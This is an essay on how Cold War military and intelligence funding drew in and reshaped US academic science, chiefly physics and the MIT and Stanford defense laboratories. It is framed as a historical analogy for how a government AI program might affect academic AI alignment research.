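# How Cold War Defense and Intelligence Programs Drew In Academic Scientists, and What That Suggests for AI Alignment Research

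## The ways a defense program can affect a university field

Since 1940 the United States government has relied on university scientists for a large part of its defense research. Military and intelligence agencies have hired professors, paid for laboratories and doctoral students, and kept some of the results secret. Historians and economists still disagree about how this affected the sciences involved. Some think it drew people away from university departments or changed the questions those departments studied, and others think the money mostly made the departments bigger.

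The same question now arises for alignment research, a much younger field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Companies do much of this research and universities do some. If the US government came to own, direct or impose secrecy on a program to build the most capable AI models, academic alignment researchers might leave to join it, change their subject to suit it, or end up with more money and students than they have now. Older fields went through something similar, and their history is the closest thing to evidence about what would happen.

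### From war work to peacetime sponsorship

In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a group of scientists organizing weapons research for the coming war, decided to give much of the work to universities instead of government laboratories or industry. In *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, former MIT president James Killian calls this decision revolutionary and the first of its kind in the country's history, though his account is a friendly one. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which absorbed the committee, signed more than 800 contracts with nonprofit institutions, mainly universities, and spent over $330 million on them. Including contracts with industry, it signed more than 2,200, worth $7.4 billion in 2020 dollars, according to Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020).

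Two wartime projects became the models for later programs. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and the University of California managed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT developed short-wave radar and long-range navigation. Most secret projects on campuses closed soon after the war. Killian says practically all universities then banned secret work on campus, though MIT and Stanford were large exceptions.

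Defense funding for universities continued after World War II. The Office of Naval Research helped them rebuild their graduate programs, on terms that left them free to choose their own students, including foreigners. Killian credits the office with the contracting rules that the rest of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (the Manhattan Project's successor) later adopted. Blank (2025), in *How the United States Gave Up Being a Science Superpower*, recounts that Congress added the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to pay for basic science outside medicine.

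Universities took the initiative in working with the agencies. The historian Peter Galison shows in *Physics Between War and Peace* (1988) that physics departments were planning their expansion from 1943 on. Harvard set up a committee to plan its own in November 1944. By late 1946 it had sold its old cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to the government for $200,000, and had lined up $590,000 of its own money and $425,000 from the Navy for a bigger one. At Princeton, the physicist John Wheeler ran a Navy-funded project to send cosmic-ray instruments up on captured German V-2 rockets. The Navy used the same flights to compare systems for radioing measurements down from a missile, so the project is hard to classify as either physics or weapons work. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, the Yale physicists Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that a high proportion of American physicists' working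 hours had been tied to national security in some way for fifteen years.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a unit of the NSF, reports in *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* that universities spent $255 million on research and development in 1953. The federal government supplied $138 million of it, or 54 percent. By 1966 federal funding had grown ninefold, to $1,261 million out of $1,715 million, and the federal share was close to its high point at 74 percent. In fiscal 2024 the federal share was 55 percent of $117.7 billion, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026).

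War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense policy, puts defense at about 85 percent of federal research and development in the Sputnik era, but this figure can overstate the military's role in universities, which received little of the federal total. In 1955 the government committed $2,045 million to research and development, of which universities proper got $140 million, according to the table *Federal obligations for research and development, by performer*. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Defense Department was still one of the largest funders of university research from 1945 to 1970, and the most important one in the physical sciences and engineering. Its funding then fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. In 1970 the department supplied about 14 percent of federal money for academic research, compared with 38 percent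 from the National Institutes of Health. In 2024 it supplied $10.2 billion, about 16 percent.

### Classification and clearances

By law, scientists may share the results of classified research only with people who have a government security clearance. An agency grants a clearance after a background check, and normally only to citizens. This creates problems for universities because foreign doctoral students usually cannot join classified projects, and students who can join may be unable to publish their theses.

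The NSF cannot classify research, but it must refer anything that might need classifying to an agency that can. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, another appendix to the National Academies report, describes how this worked for researchers with ordinary open grants. In December 1980 the NSF approved a grant for cryptography research. The award letter required the researcher to notify the NSF of any result that might need classifying, and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. The NSF expected basic research to be classified only "in very rare instances", but a professor who had no clearance and had never agreed to do secret work could still produce a result that the government then made secret.

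### Five channels

A defense program can act on a university field in five ways:

- It can hire scientists full time. The Radiation Laboratory took its staff from 69 academic institutions.
- It can buy part of their time, as consultants or for a summer. JASON, a group made up largely of academic scientists, has advised the Defense Department since 1960, mostly in summer sessions.
- It can pay a university to run a contract laboratory, which has its own staff and budget and often does classified work. Los Alamos under the University of California is the best-known case.
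- It can make open grants, whose results anyone may read, for subjects with a military use. The Navy's money for the Harvard cyclotron was of this kind.
- It can control what researchers publish, whoever paid for the work. In 1978 the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a fine and prison. It withdrew the order within months.

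Full-time hiring is the easiest of these to see from outside, because the scientist's name disappears from the faculty list. A professor who consults stays on the faculty and keeps teaching, so the field loses only hours and attention, if it loses anything. Researchers also stay in their posts when a program controls publication, and the field loses only the results that the program withholds.

Contract laboratories are the most common source of confusion in the statistics. In 1955 the government committed $135 million to laboratories that universities ran for it, almost as much as it committed to the universities themselves. University spending totals still combine the two. Johns Hopkins reported $4.1 billion of research spending in 2024, the most of any American university, but $2.55 billion of that was for its Applied Physics Laboratory, which began as a wartime project on fuses for shells.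 The Defense Department has told NCSES that more than 90 percent of the development money it reports for universities goes to laboratories separate from academic departments. A large defense budget at a university can therefore have very little effect on the professors and students in its physics department, although it can affect them a good deal if the laboratory hires the department's graduates or outbids it for staff.

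Unlike hiring, open grants expand a university field, at least at first, by paying for more students, assistants and equipment. Any harm they do comes from which subjects get the money.

### Drain and reshaping

Defense money can drain a university field or reshape it, and these are separate complaints. A drain is the field's loss of researchers or teachers to a program outside it. Reshaping is a change the sponsor causes in the questions, methods and students the field takes up. It can happen without any loss of people, as when a department doubles in size on Navy money and ends up studying different things.

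The obvious evidence for a drain is how many people a field's departments employ, how many leave, and where they go. The number of new doctorates matters as much. A program that takes ten professors and pays to train fifty students may leave the field short of teachers for five years but larger after ten, so whether there appears to be a drain can depend on when one counts.

In 1945, Princeton's physics department warned in a draft annual report, quoted by Galison, that many of its members, especially the younger ones, were getting very attractive offers because of their war records, and that if they drifted away it might take "a generation to restore the department". The offers came from industry and other universities. The war program had already taken these physicists from Princeton, and the fame it brought them now threatened to draw them away again. But the department was also using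 the report to request a great deal of money, so it had reason to make the danger sound large.

To detect reshaping, one would look at the topics of papers and dissertations and at what students learn. Here, finding a change is easier than showing that the sponsor caused it. *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, a critical study of military work at Stanford, found that the scientists carried out each project objectively, but that the supply of money biased which projects they chose. This is probably the most plausible way for reshaping to happen, because nobody has to falsify a result or take an order, and each scientist can truthfully say that the work is good.

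Galison's Harvard material shows why the charge is still hard to prove. In December 1944, well before the Navy put money into the cyclotron, the physicist Edwin Kemble argued on scientific grounds that the department should move from spectroscopy, its old strength, to nuclear and solid-state physics. The main problems of spectroscopy, he wrote, had largely been solved, and more work would bring diminishing returns. Later that month he told Harvard's president that a bigger program was imperative for "our future national safety". Wheeler, at Princeton, suggested using Army bombers to carry cosmic-ray experiments, partly to save research money for research. The topics did change, and military money paid for much of the change, but some of the physicists had wanted it beforehand and went looking for a sponsor.

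Basic research, meaning work with no particular application in view, rose from 43 percent of university research spending in 1953 to 62 percent in 1958, according to NCSES's *Total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Federal support was growing fast in those years. This is evidence against the crudest version of the reshaping claim, that military money simply pulled universities toward building gadgets. It is only weak evidence against the Stanford version, since a physicist doing basic research may still have chosen the branch that the Navy liked.

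What researchers do after the funding ends is the best evidence of how a defense program affected their field. If they return to their old questions, the sponsor was probably steering their research. If they find another sponsor and continue the same work, they had adopted the questions as their own, whatever first drew them in. If they leave the university altogether, the funding had been keeping the field larger than it would otherwise have been.

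The United States ran something close to this test around 1970. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department's research money to work related to specific military functions, and a long cut in its university funding followed. Gross and colleagues find that universities then had fewer scientists and produced fewer doctorates and less research. Young scientists who had defense funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. This evidence suggests that defense money in the 1960s was keeping scientists in universities rather than draining them away. It is weaker evidence on whether the money reshaped fields, because a field can shrink without going back to what it used to study.

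### The missing comparison

Every claim about a sponsor's effect on a field compares what happened with what would have happened without the sponsor. Nobody can observe how American physics, for example, would have developed without the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission.

The simplest way to estimate the effect of defense money is to compare a field before and after the money arrived, but this works poorly for the 1940s because so much else changed in the same few years. The G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education, sent many students into physics departments. War-surplus equipment made new experiments cheap, and nuclear physics was exciting in its own right. Some of the growth would surely have happened without defense money, but no one can say how much.

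Nationally, federal money for university research grew ninefold between 1953 and 1966, while money from all other sources nearly quadrupled. It is therefore unlikely that federal spending simply drove out other funding, an effect economists call crowding out. But the national totals also don't show whether universities, states and companies would have spent still more had Washington spent less.

Axios, describing an earlier working paper by Gross and Sampat, reports that by 1970 patenting in the United States was more than 50 percent greater than in Britain or France, relative to prewar levels. But Britain and France had also been through bombing or occupation, so the wartime research contracts can hardly explain the whole difference.

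Gross and colleagues get closer to measuring the effect of the cuts by comparing young scientists who had defense funding in 1970 with others who did not. But defense officials had chosen whom to fund, and they may have chosen people who would have found it easier to move to industry anyway. The cuts also affected the scientists without defense funding, who worked in the same departments and competed for the same jobs and remaining grants. If the cuts hurt them too, the comparison understates the damage.

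Secrecy makes these effects harder to measure. In a count of papers, a scientist who moves to a classified laboratory and stops publishing looks the same as one who has stopped working. Outsiders can count what the open field lost, but they cannot measure what the secret program gained, or how much of it would eventually have appeared in journals if the scientist had stayed.

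## Physics: military funding, graduate training and the dispute over distortion

Before the Second World War the federal government played little part in university research, as David Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, told the Nuclear Museum. After the war, almost all the money for physics research came from agencies that made or used weapons. The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military needs had changed the science by redirecting physicists' work, while physicists kept an illusion of autonomy. Other historians think he was comparing Cold War physics with a pure physics that never existed.

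### What Forman counted

In Forman's best-known figures, the military supplied 96 percent of the money for basic research in academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Kaiser (2020), discussing these figures in a lecture at MIT, points out that the NSF opened between those dates. The military share rose even though physicists could now apply to a civilian sponsor. By Forman's count, total money for basic physics research also rose 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War.

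Forman's figures include the Atomic Energy Commission. It was formally a civilian agency, but he counted it as military, along with the Defense Department, because it was responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. McMillen, then the NSF's acting program director for physics, gathered similar data in *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*. He put federal spending on unclassified basic research in physics departments at $17.1 million for the year ending in June 1953. The Commission supplied 55 percent of it, the Navy 27 percent, the Air Force 7 percent and the Army 4 percent. The military share is therefore 93 percent with the Commission, which is fairly close to Forman's figure, and 38 percent without it. McMillen left out classified work and thought his total could be off by 5 or 10 percent, so the remaining gap between the two counts probably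 doesn't mean much.

The percentages also can't cover the full cost of university physics. In *The AEC's Physics Research*, a 1953 speech to the American Physical Society, the Commission's research director, Johnson, said that his contracts usually paid professors for only part of their time and that universities put in substantial funds of their own. A military share of 98 percent can hardly include those contributions. Forman probably measured only outside research money, which was not a department's whole budget but largely determined what equipment it could buy and how many research students it could support.

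Johnson's account suggests that physicists might not have noticed anything military about the Commission's money. He told his audience that most of the physics he funded was unclassified, and that university scientists usually proposed the projects. He said the Commission had built some of its largest accelerators without foreseeing any practical use for them. He also offered a mock uncertainty principle, that the more exactly a sponsor defines the practical purpose of research, the less reason a scientist has to do it. Johnson had reason to be reassuring, because he knew that some physicists thought the Commission was too interested in applied work. But his program was clearly large, since 94 of the 123 papers on cosmic rays, mesons, neutrons and nuclear reactions at the same meeting came from work the Commission had supported.

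### Physicists as a war commodity

Johnson called the training of students an important byproduct of this research, but other documents suggest that the Commission cared about it more than that. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, quotes an internal memo of July 1951 that recommended deciding how many accelerators to build by dividing the number of nuclear physicists eager to use one by five, the size of an effective team. This came to about two machines a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. In 1948 the Commission's scientific advisers had said that physics needed only one accelerator of a new, more powerful class, but the Commission built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. This evidence suggests that the Commission was willing to let physicists choose their problems because it wanted physicists to be available to it.

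Leaders of the profession encouraged people to think of scientists as a commodity. Henry Barton of the American Institute of Physics said in 1948 that in an emergency the country would readily spend a million dollars to survey and conserve its rubber or tin, and that trained people were a far more important commodity. Two years later Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who was by then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called scientific manpower a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile and ration. But the National Manpower Council, a survey group at Columbia University, warned the White House that scientists "cannot be stockpiled like commodities", according to Physics Today's *Scientific Manpower*.

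Kaiser (2012) reports in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the annual number of physics doctorates in the United States doubled about every thirteen years from 1890 to 1941. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, reaching about 500, and it then stayed between 500 and 600 through the 1950s. The military doesn't account for all of the postwar growth, because veterans were returning to every field on the G.I. Bill, and engineering and psychology grew almost as fast as physics.

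It took off again after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials had been warning for two years that the Soviets were training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The ratio came from Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard, one of two Russian émigrés studying Soviet education at research centers that the CIA secretly funded. DeWitt had included caveats, such as that many Soviet students took their degrees by correspondence and never entered a laboratory. The other émigré, Alexander Korol at MIT, refused to print the two countries' enrollments side by side.

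People also misdescribed what the ratio measured. Kaiser found that it held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. Replacing agriculture and health with science and mathematics shrinks the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. In physics alone, the United States was ahead by two to one. Anyone could have checked this in DeWitt's published tables. The physicist Hans Bethe repeated the ratio in radio talks, but in the margin of his script he pencilled a question to himself about where it had come from.

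Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which put about $1 billion into education in fields it considered useful for defense. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, about 1,750 a year, while American universities were producing only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The result in physics, according to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, was a rise from about 500 doctorates in 1960 to about 1,600 in 1970. The number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

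Other countries give some idea of what might have happened without the Cold War money. In Britain, physics doctorates grew at exactly the same rate as doctorates in all fields during the decade after Sputnik. In Canada they grew more slowly than the rest. The Soviet Union most resembled the United States, with physics growing faster than any other field in both countries. These are only a few countries, and they differed in many ways besides their defense budgets. But Britain and Canada had also worked on the atomic bomb and had similar universities, so the glamour of nuclear physics can't fully explain the American boom.

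The new students also included a smaller share of women. Women earned about 16 percent of American bachelor's degrees in physics each year in the 1930s, but only 4 percent in the 1950s. Their share of doctorates fell from 4 percent to 2 percent. Kaiser thinks the Cold War was partly responsible. He found plenty of evidence of prejudice in the departments' files, but he doesn't show how much of the decline came from that prejudice and how much from the sponsors.

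### The collapse of jobs

In 1964 the American Institute of Physics reported that the country had had 17,300 trained physicists in 1960 for some 29,000 physics jobs, and it expected the shortage to reach 20,000 by 1970. The institute also ran a placement service where new physicists met employers, and Kaiser has recovered its figures:

| Year | Job seekers registered | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
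| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

The service covered government and industrial laboratories as well as universities, but it would have missed any job an employer filled privately. The true ratio in 1971 was therefore surely better than twenty to one, though nobody disputes that the market had collapsed.

Academic physics suffered several setbacks at about the same time. Defense Department auditors concluded that paying for basic research on campuses had been a poor investment. Vietnam War protesters wanted the military off campus for different reasons. The government stopped exempting undergraduates from the draft in 1967 and graduate students in 1969. It then cut both the defense and education budgets as relations with the Soviet Union improved and the economy worsened.

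Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 percent by 1980, according to Kaiser. Hecht puts the fall at 37 percent, from about 1,600 to about 1,000 a year. Either fall was much steeper than the 8 percent drop in doctorates across universities as a whole. But large falls weren't limited to the sciences that the Pentagon had favored. By Kaiser's figures, doctorates fell by 42 percent in mathematics, 31 percent in chemistry and 39 percent in history. Some of the fall in physics must therefore have come from a general glut of people with doctorates, and the end of military money made it worse.

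### Crowded classrooms and quantum mechanics

Kaiser's most original argument is that the boom changed what physicists learned by enlarging their classes. His test case is quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the scale of atoms. It predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies about the world. In the 1930s American professors treated that argument as part of the subject, but by the 1950s most had dropped it from their courses and were teaching students to calculate.

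One piece of evidence is a set of notebooks that doctoral students at Caltech passed down from 1929 to 1969, in which each student recorded the questions from his oral examination. In the 1930s the examiners asked about the role of the observer and whether the uncertainty principle limits what physics can explain. Students in the early 1950s who prepared from those entries felt cheated. One complained that his work on paradoxes and "queer logical points" had been useless, and another advised his successors to memorize the standard problems.

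Kaiser then collected lecture notes and enrollment figures from first-year graduate courses of the mid-1950s. Interpretive material took up about 13 percent of the notes in the courses he classes as philosophical, which averaged 13 students, and less than 3 percent in those he classes as pragmatic, which averaged 39. He also examined the 6,261 problems in the 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics that American physicists published between 1949 and 1978. About one problem in ten required an answer in words while enrollments were rising, compared with nearly half in books published soon after the crash.

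Examinations changed in the same way. Stanford's physics faculty, overwhelmed by incoming classes of nearly fifty, switched to a true-or-false general examination and kept it for almost twenty years. When enrollment fell by more than half, they made essay questions 40 percent of the test. In the mid-1950s, Berkeley's physics department denied tenure to Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. His colleagues considered him a productive researcher and a good teacher, but they complained that his subject did not supply dissertation topics. The department had so many doctoral students that every professor had to supervise a share of them.

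Kaiser considers other explanations. Physicists had not solved the puzzles; researchers abroad were still working on them. War work had probably made many physicists more impatient with philosophy, as Galison and others have argued, but several veterans of the wartime laboratories went home and taught quantum mechanics in the old philosophical style. Employers' wishes did not seem to matter either, since the style of a department's course did not correlate with where its graduates found work.

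The comparison between classrooms in the same decade is the strongest evidence that class size affected teaching. Because the classes were taught at roughly the same time, a general change of mood among physicists can't explain the difference, though a professor who liked philosophy may also have attracted fewer students or worked at a smaller university. The textbook evidence is harder to interpret. By the mid-1970s classes were smaller, but military funding had also shrunk, and many students had turned against both the Pentagon and rote calculation. Any of these changes could have brought back the essay questions. Evidence from Western Europe gives the class-size explanation a little support. Universities there faced little enrollment pressure after the war, and their quantum mechanics textbooks kept long philosophical sections, which American reviewers found excessive.

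If Kaiser is right, the military changed the content of physics even though no one in the government had a view on quantum philosophy. Officials wanted more physicists, and professors who had to teach forty students at a time chose material they could grade.

### The maser and the laser

Forman built his article around quantum electronics, the field that grew out of the maser and the laser. Both devices use an effect that Einstein described in 1917. An atom with extra energy can release it as radiation when radiation of the right frequency passes by, and the released radiation matches the radiation that triggered it. A maser uses this effect to produce or amplify microwaves, and a laser does the same with light.

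The maser came from a laboratory that owed its existence to the military. Columbia University founded its Radiation Laboratory in 1942 to develop tubes for radar. After the war the Army Signal Corps gave it $250,000 a year, which Hecht says was enough for a staff of twenty, nearly as many graduate students, and summer pay for several professors. The physicist Charles Townes conceived of the maser while running the laboratory from 1950 to 1952. He and two colleagues had one working in the spring of 1954.

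*The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg 1988) reports that early in 1957 an official of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research suggested that Townes and other senior physicists at Columbia try to push the maser to higher frequencies. Most physicists expected this to get harder as the frequency rose. When Townes worked through the equations late that summer, he realized that visible light might be easier than the infrared. He wrote up the theory with Arthur Schawlow of Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Townes was a consultant, and in July 1958 he asked the Air Force office for money to build a laser using potassium vapor. He got the money quickly. He told the Air Force that the device would be useful for studying spectra and measuring lengths.

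Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had been thinking along the same lines. He left without his degree in March 1958 and joined TRG, a small company that got most of its income from military contracts. TRG asked the Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency for $300,000. The agency was interested in beam weapons and had more money than it could easily spend, so it awarded $999,000 and classified the program. Gould could still present some unclassified calculations from the project at a conference in June 1959.

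None of these sponsored projects produced the first laser. Potassium vapor attacked the seals of Columbia's apparatus and darkened the glass. Theodore Maiman built the first laser with a ruby in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories, using company money and against his supervisor's advice. But Hughes was a large defense contractor, Maiman had just designed a lightweight ruby maser for the Signal Corps, and his first ruby was left over from maser experiments. By the end of the year other groups had built four more kinds of laser, including a helium-neon laser by Ali Javan and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories. Javan, a former student of Townes, chose gases because their simplicity made the physics easier to study.

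The military services paid for much of the background research on the laser, suggested the line of work to Townes, and offered TRG three times what it had asked for. That makes it hard to describe the laser as the product of a Columbia scientist's pure curiosity for which the Pentagon later found a use, but it is about as hard to find a point where military needs pulled anyone away from the work he would have preferred. Townes wanted a better instrument for spectroscopy, and the managers at Bell Laboratories wanted to send messages on light. Bromberg argues that academic, industrial and military scientists were not separate groups in the 1950s. Professors sat on Defense Department committees and consulted for companies, and the program officers who funded them were often loyal to their own scientific disciplines. An inventor in that world would have seen the scientific, commercial and military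 uses of his device from the start.

### Whether physics was distorted

Forman drew a harsher conclusion. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", and that the work had only instrumental significance for their military patrons. His charge combines two claims, that military sponsorship changed the direction of physics and that physicists deceived themselves about it, and either could be true without the other.

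In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles accepts that defense agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957. But he thinks physics flourished under them and became more diverse, with particle physics growing alongside the branches that served national security directly. He replies to Forman that there was no undistorted physics to depart from. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do with the support they can get, and prewar physicists had patrons too, including industry.

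The funding pattern partly supports each side of the dispute. By McMillen's figures for 1953, nuclear physics received 64 percent of federal money for unclassified basic research in physics departments. Solid-state physics, which includes semiconductors and magnetic materials, received 10 percent, atomic and molecular physics received 5 percent, and acoustics received about $200,000 out of $17 million. Nuclear work made up 69 percent of the total in the largest departments, which received the most money, and 22 percent in colleges that awarded few doctorates or none.

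If military usefulness had decided which subjects grew, solid-state physics should have done better than it did and high-energy particle physics worse. More than half of the $17.1 million went to large accelerator programs, and Johnson could promise no application for the biggest machines. That counts against a simple version of Forman's thesis. It counts less against a version in which the Commission paid for particle physics to keep nuclear physicists available. In 1953, three quarters of the new physics PhDs it had supported took jobs with the Commission. McMillen's survey also left out engineering departments and most applied contracts, where solid-state research may have had other funding.

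Nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the behavior of the material it passes through, supports Forman's view better. Physics Today's *Cold War science* summarizes research by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that the whole field arose from the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. Without missile defense, physicists might have come to these questions later or in a different order. But the field is ordinary physics by any standard, so Kevles could fairly question whether it is a distortion of anything.

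It is harder to say which subjects shrank, because McMillen's data cover a single year and so show which were small but not which were declining. The clearest loss is in the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Kaiser documents. It is also the best answer to Kevles, because we can see that Americans had stopped asking certain questions without having to define a pure or natural physics. We only need to compare American courses of the 1950s with European textbooks of the same years, or with American courses of the 1930s. Some Americans started asking these questions again when the boom ended. In 1972, for example, Stanford's physicists opened an informal seminar on speculations in physics. This is roughly what one would expect if the conditions of the boom had been holding the subject back.

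Kaiser objects to Forman on different grounds. He calls the thesis "dollar determinism" because it goes straight from the source of the money to the ideas and leaves out what happened in departments, classrooms and laboratories. This objection seems right, and it also makes the accusation of self-deception less convincing. A physicist at Berkeley in 1955 could choose his own problem, and his sponsor usually didn't tell him what to find. But he couldn't choose how much money went to accelerators or how many doctoral students his department had to train. Kevles is right that "distortion" is the wrong word unless someone can say what undistorted physics would have looked like. Good evidence supports Forman's weaker claim that military sponsorship changed which physics Americans did.

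### Whether physics was drained

Universities had no lasting shortage of physicists. The number of departments awarding doctorates nearly tripled between 1950 and 1970, and each needed a faculty. According to Johnson, about two-thirds of the people in the Atomic Energy Commission's basic physics program worked in university laboratories, and the rest worked in government laboratories.

Many of the graduates did leave academia. In 1953, for the first time, more new physics PhDs went into industry than into academic jobs. Industrial research was expanding quickly, partly on defense contracts, and companies offered physicists good salaries, pleasant surroundings and freedom to choose their research. Universities had to compete with these companies and with the contract laboratories that some universities ran. Until the mid-1960s, employers at the placement service had more jobs than there were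 candidates, so some departments probably struggled to hire. But the agencies that took the graduates also paid to train their replacements, and nationally the supply kept up.

The nearest thing to a drain was that each student got less attention. Departments grew, but at least in the places Kaiser studied, enrollment grew faster than the faculty could comfortably handle, and professors who were also building accelerators and attending committees in Washington gave true-or-false examinations. The actual loss of people came after 1970, when the sponsors withdrew. Young physicists had trained for jobs that no longer existed, and some went into computing or optics. This is consistent with the wider exodus that Gross and colleagues measured.

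## MIT and Stanford: classified laboratories on campus and their removal

Some of the contract laboratories that hired physicists belonged to universities with large physics departments. MIT ran two big ones, and Stanford owned a research institute with more professional staff than the university had professors. After student protests in 1969, both universities gave up part of this work. We can therefore compare their physics departments before and after, but the Defense Department was also cutting its university funding in those years.

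### How the laboratories started

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Air Force advisers set up a committee on air defense and packed it with people from MIT. When the Korean War began, the Air Force asked MIT to expand the air-defense studies into a full laboratory. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, recounts that two of MIT's leading electronics researchers, Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias, were reluctant to take on more military work, but that a series of summer studies eased the faculty into it. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory, in the Boston suburbs, in 1951. The laboratory worked on radar and on the computers for a national air-defense network. By the late 1960s, 98 percent of its money came from the Defense Department.

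MIT's other large laboratory, the Instrumentation Laboratory, was older and stood next to the campus. The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded it in 1932, with money from the Sperry Gyroscope company, to build gunsights for ships. Its work on gyroscopes led to inertial guidance, a way for a vehicle to track its own position without a compass or signals from the ground. The laboratory designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. In 1968 it employed about 1,900 people, a third of them engineers and scientists, and the year before it spent about $53 million. The Defense Department provided more than half of its budget.

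These sums were large compared with MIT's spending on ordinary academic work. In the 1950s The Harvard Crimson reported that government projects at MIT came to about $28 million a year, most of it for Lincoln, the Instrumentation Laboratory and a classified Navy project in Washington. MIT's academic budget for the previous year was just under $15 million.

Stanford's leaders disagreed about whether to follow MIT. Frederick Terman, the dean of engineering, had directed Harvard's wartime research on countering enemy radar, and he wanted as much federal money as Stanford could get. The university's president, Donald Tresidder, encouraged defense contracts but feared depending on them. "The hand which holds the purse strings sways the throne," he told other university presidents in 1947. Stanford Magazine's *Exploiting a Wonderful Opportunity* (2012), which the historian Rebecca Lowen adapted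 from her book on Stanford, describes how Tresidder founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to bring in private money instead. When the institute started to pursue government contracts, he fired its director. But he reluctantly agreed to Terman's plans before he died early in 1948.

SRI soon turned to the military because companies didn't pay enough to cover its costs. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that Stanford had to advance it about $600,000. A new director went after military contracts, and within a few years revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. By 1965 about 64 percent of its revenue came from the armed services. Leslie's figures for the end of the decade show how large it had become:

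| | SRI | Stanford University |
|---|---|---|
| Professional staff or faculty, 1968 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Contract revenue, 1968 | $64 million | $76 million |
| Military contracts, 1969 | $28.7 million | $16.4 million |

SRI's headquarters were a couple of miles from campus, but Stanford also had classified work inside its engineering school. Blank (2009), in *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part X*, traces this to 1953, when the Office of Naval Research told Terman to put military-funded projects in a separate building. Stanford moved its applied electronics research into a new Applied Electronics Laboratory. Two years later it merged this laboratory with the one for basic research, because keeping classified and unclassified work apart took too much administration.

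### Salaries, courses and theses

Lowen's *Creating the Cold War University* argues that administrators did much to make universities dependent on outside patrons, whereas the usual account had credited the military and the scientists. Terman, for example, advised Stanford to pay professors' salaries partly from government contracts and to spend the money this saved on equipment and staff that might attract more contracts. This was an effective way to build up an engineering school, but it meant Stanford would have trouble paying its existing faculty if the contracts ended.

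Overhead payments had a similar effect. A government contract pays for the research and for a share of overhead, meaning general costs such as buildings and administration. Overhead made up $10.4 million of the Instrumentation Laboratory's spending in 1967, nearly a fifth of the total. MIT's comptroller, Paul Cusick, warned in 1969 that losing the laboratories could leave the university with an extra $12 million in overhead costs, presumably because many of these costs would have remained after the contracts ended.

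The Instrumentation Laboratory also affected what MIT taught. Navy and Air Force administrators helped the faculty design graduate programs for military officers, who could take courses in "Weapons Systems Engineering". Companies sent engineers to summer courses, and the laboratory hired some of them. Draper said he kept salaries low so that his staff would move on to industry. He seems to have seen the laboratory partly as a training school for defense contractors, so it is hard to count those departures as a loss.

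Bridger notes Leslie's finding that Draper's research determined almost everything he taught. Leslie also found that even before the war, many of Draper's students wrote dissertations on topics Sperry had approved. By the late 1960s everyone on the laboratory's payroll needed a security clearance, so the government had to approve any student who wanted to do paid thesis research there, even for an open thesis. Staff at Lincoln said that most of their classified material was background documents from the government, but according to MIT's own fact sheet, 40 percent of Lincoln's research was classified.

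William Rambo of Stanford's electronics laboratories said in 1966 that virtually all of their faculty and a third of their students held clearances. He meant this to show that the work wasn't very secret, but it shows that classified research was a normal part of graduate training in electronics. We can't tell from it how many students wrote classified theses, since a student might need a clearance only to read a document or attend a meeting. A faculty committee reviewed the matter the next year and found little evidence that secrecy had damaged academic values. It defended students' right to work on classified contracts and called any restriction paternalistic. This argument is weaker if most of the professors who could supervise a student were doing military work.

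Leslie goes further than the committee's critics, arguing that "in many disciplines, the military set the paradigm for postwar American science" (quoted in *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017). Like Forman's thesis about physics, this claim is hard to prove from budgets alone. The best evidence for it at Stanford is how the Defense Department chose among proposals. Professors submitted most of these unprompted, but the department received four to ten times as many as it could fund. According to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, a proposal could be funded only if outside scientists judged that it had merit and a military laboratory judged that the results would help its own work.

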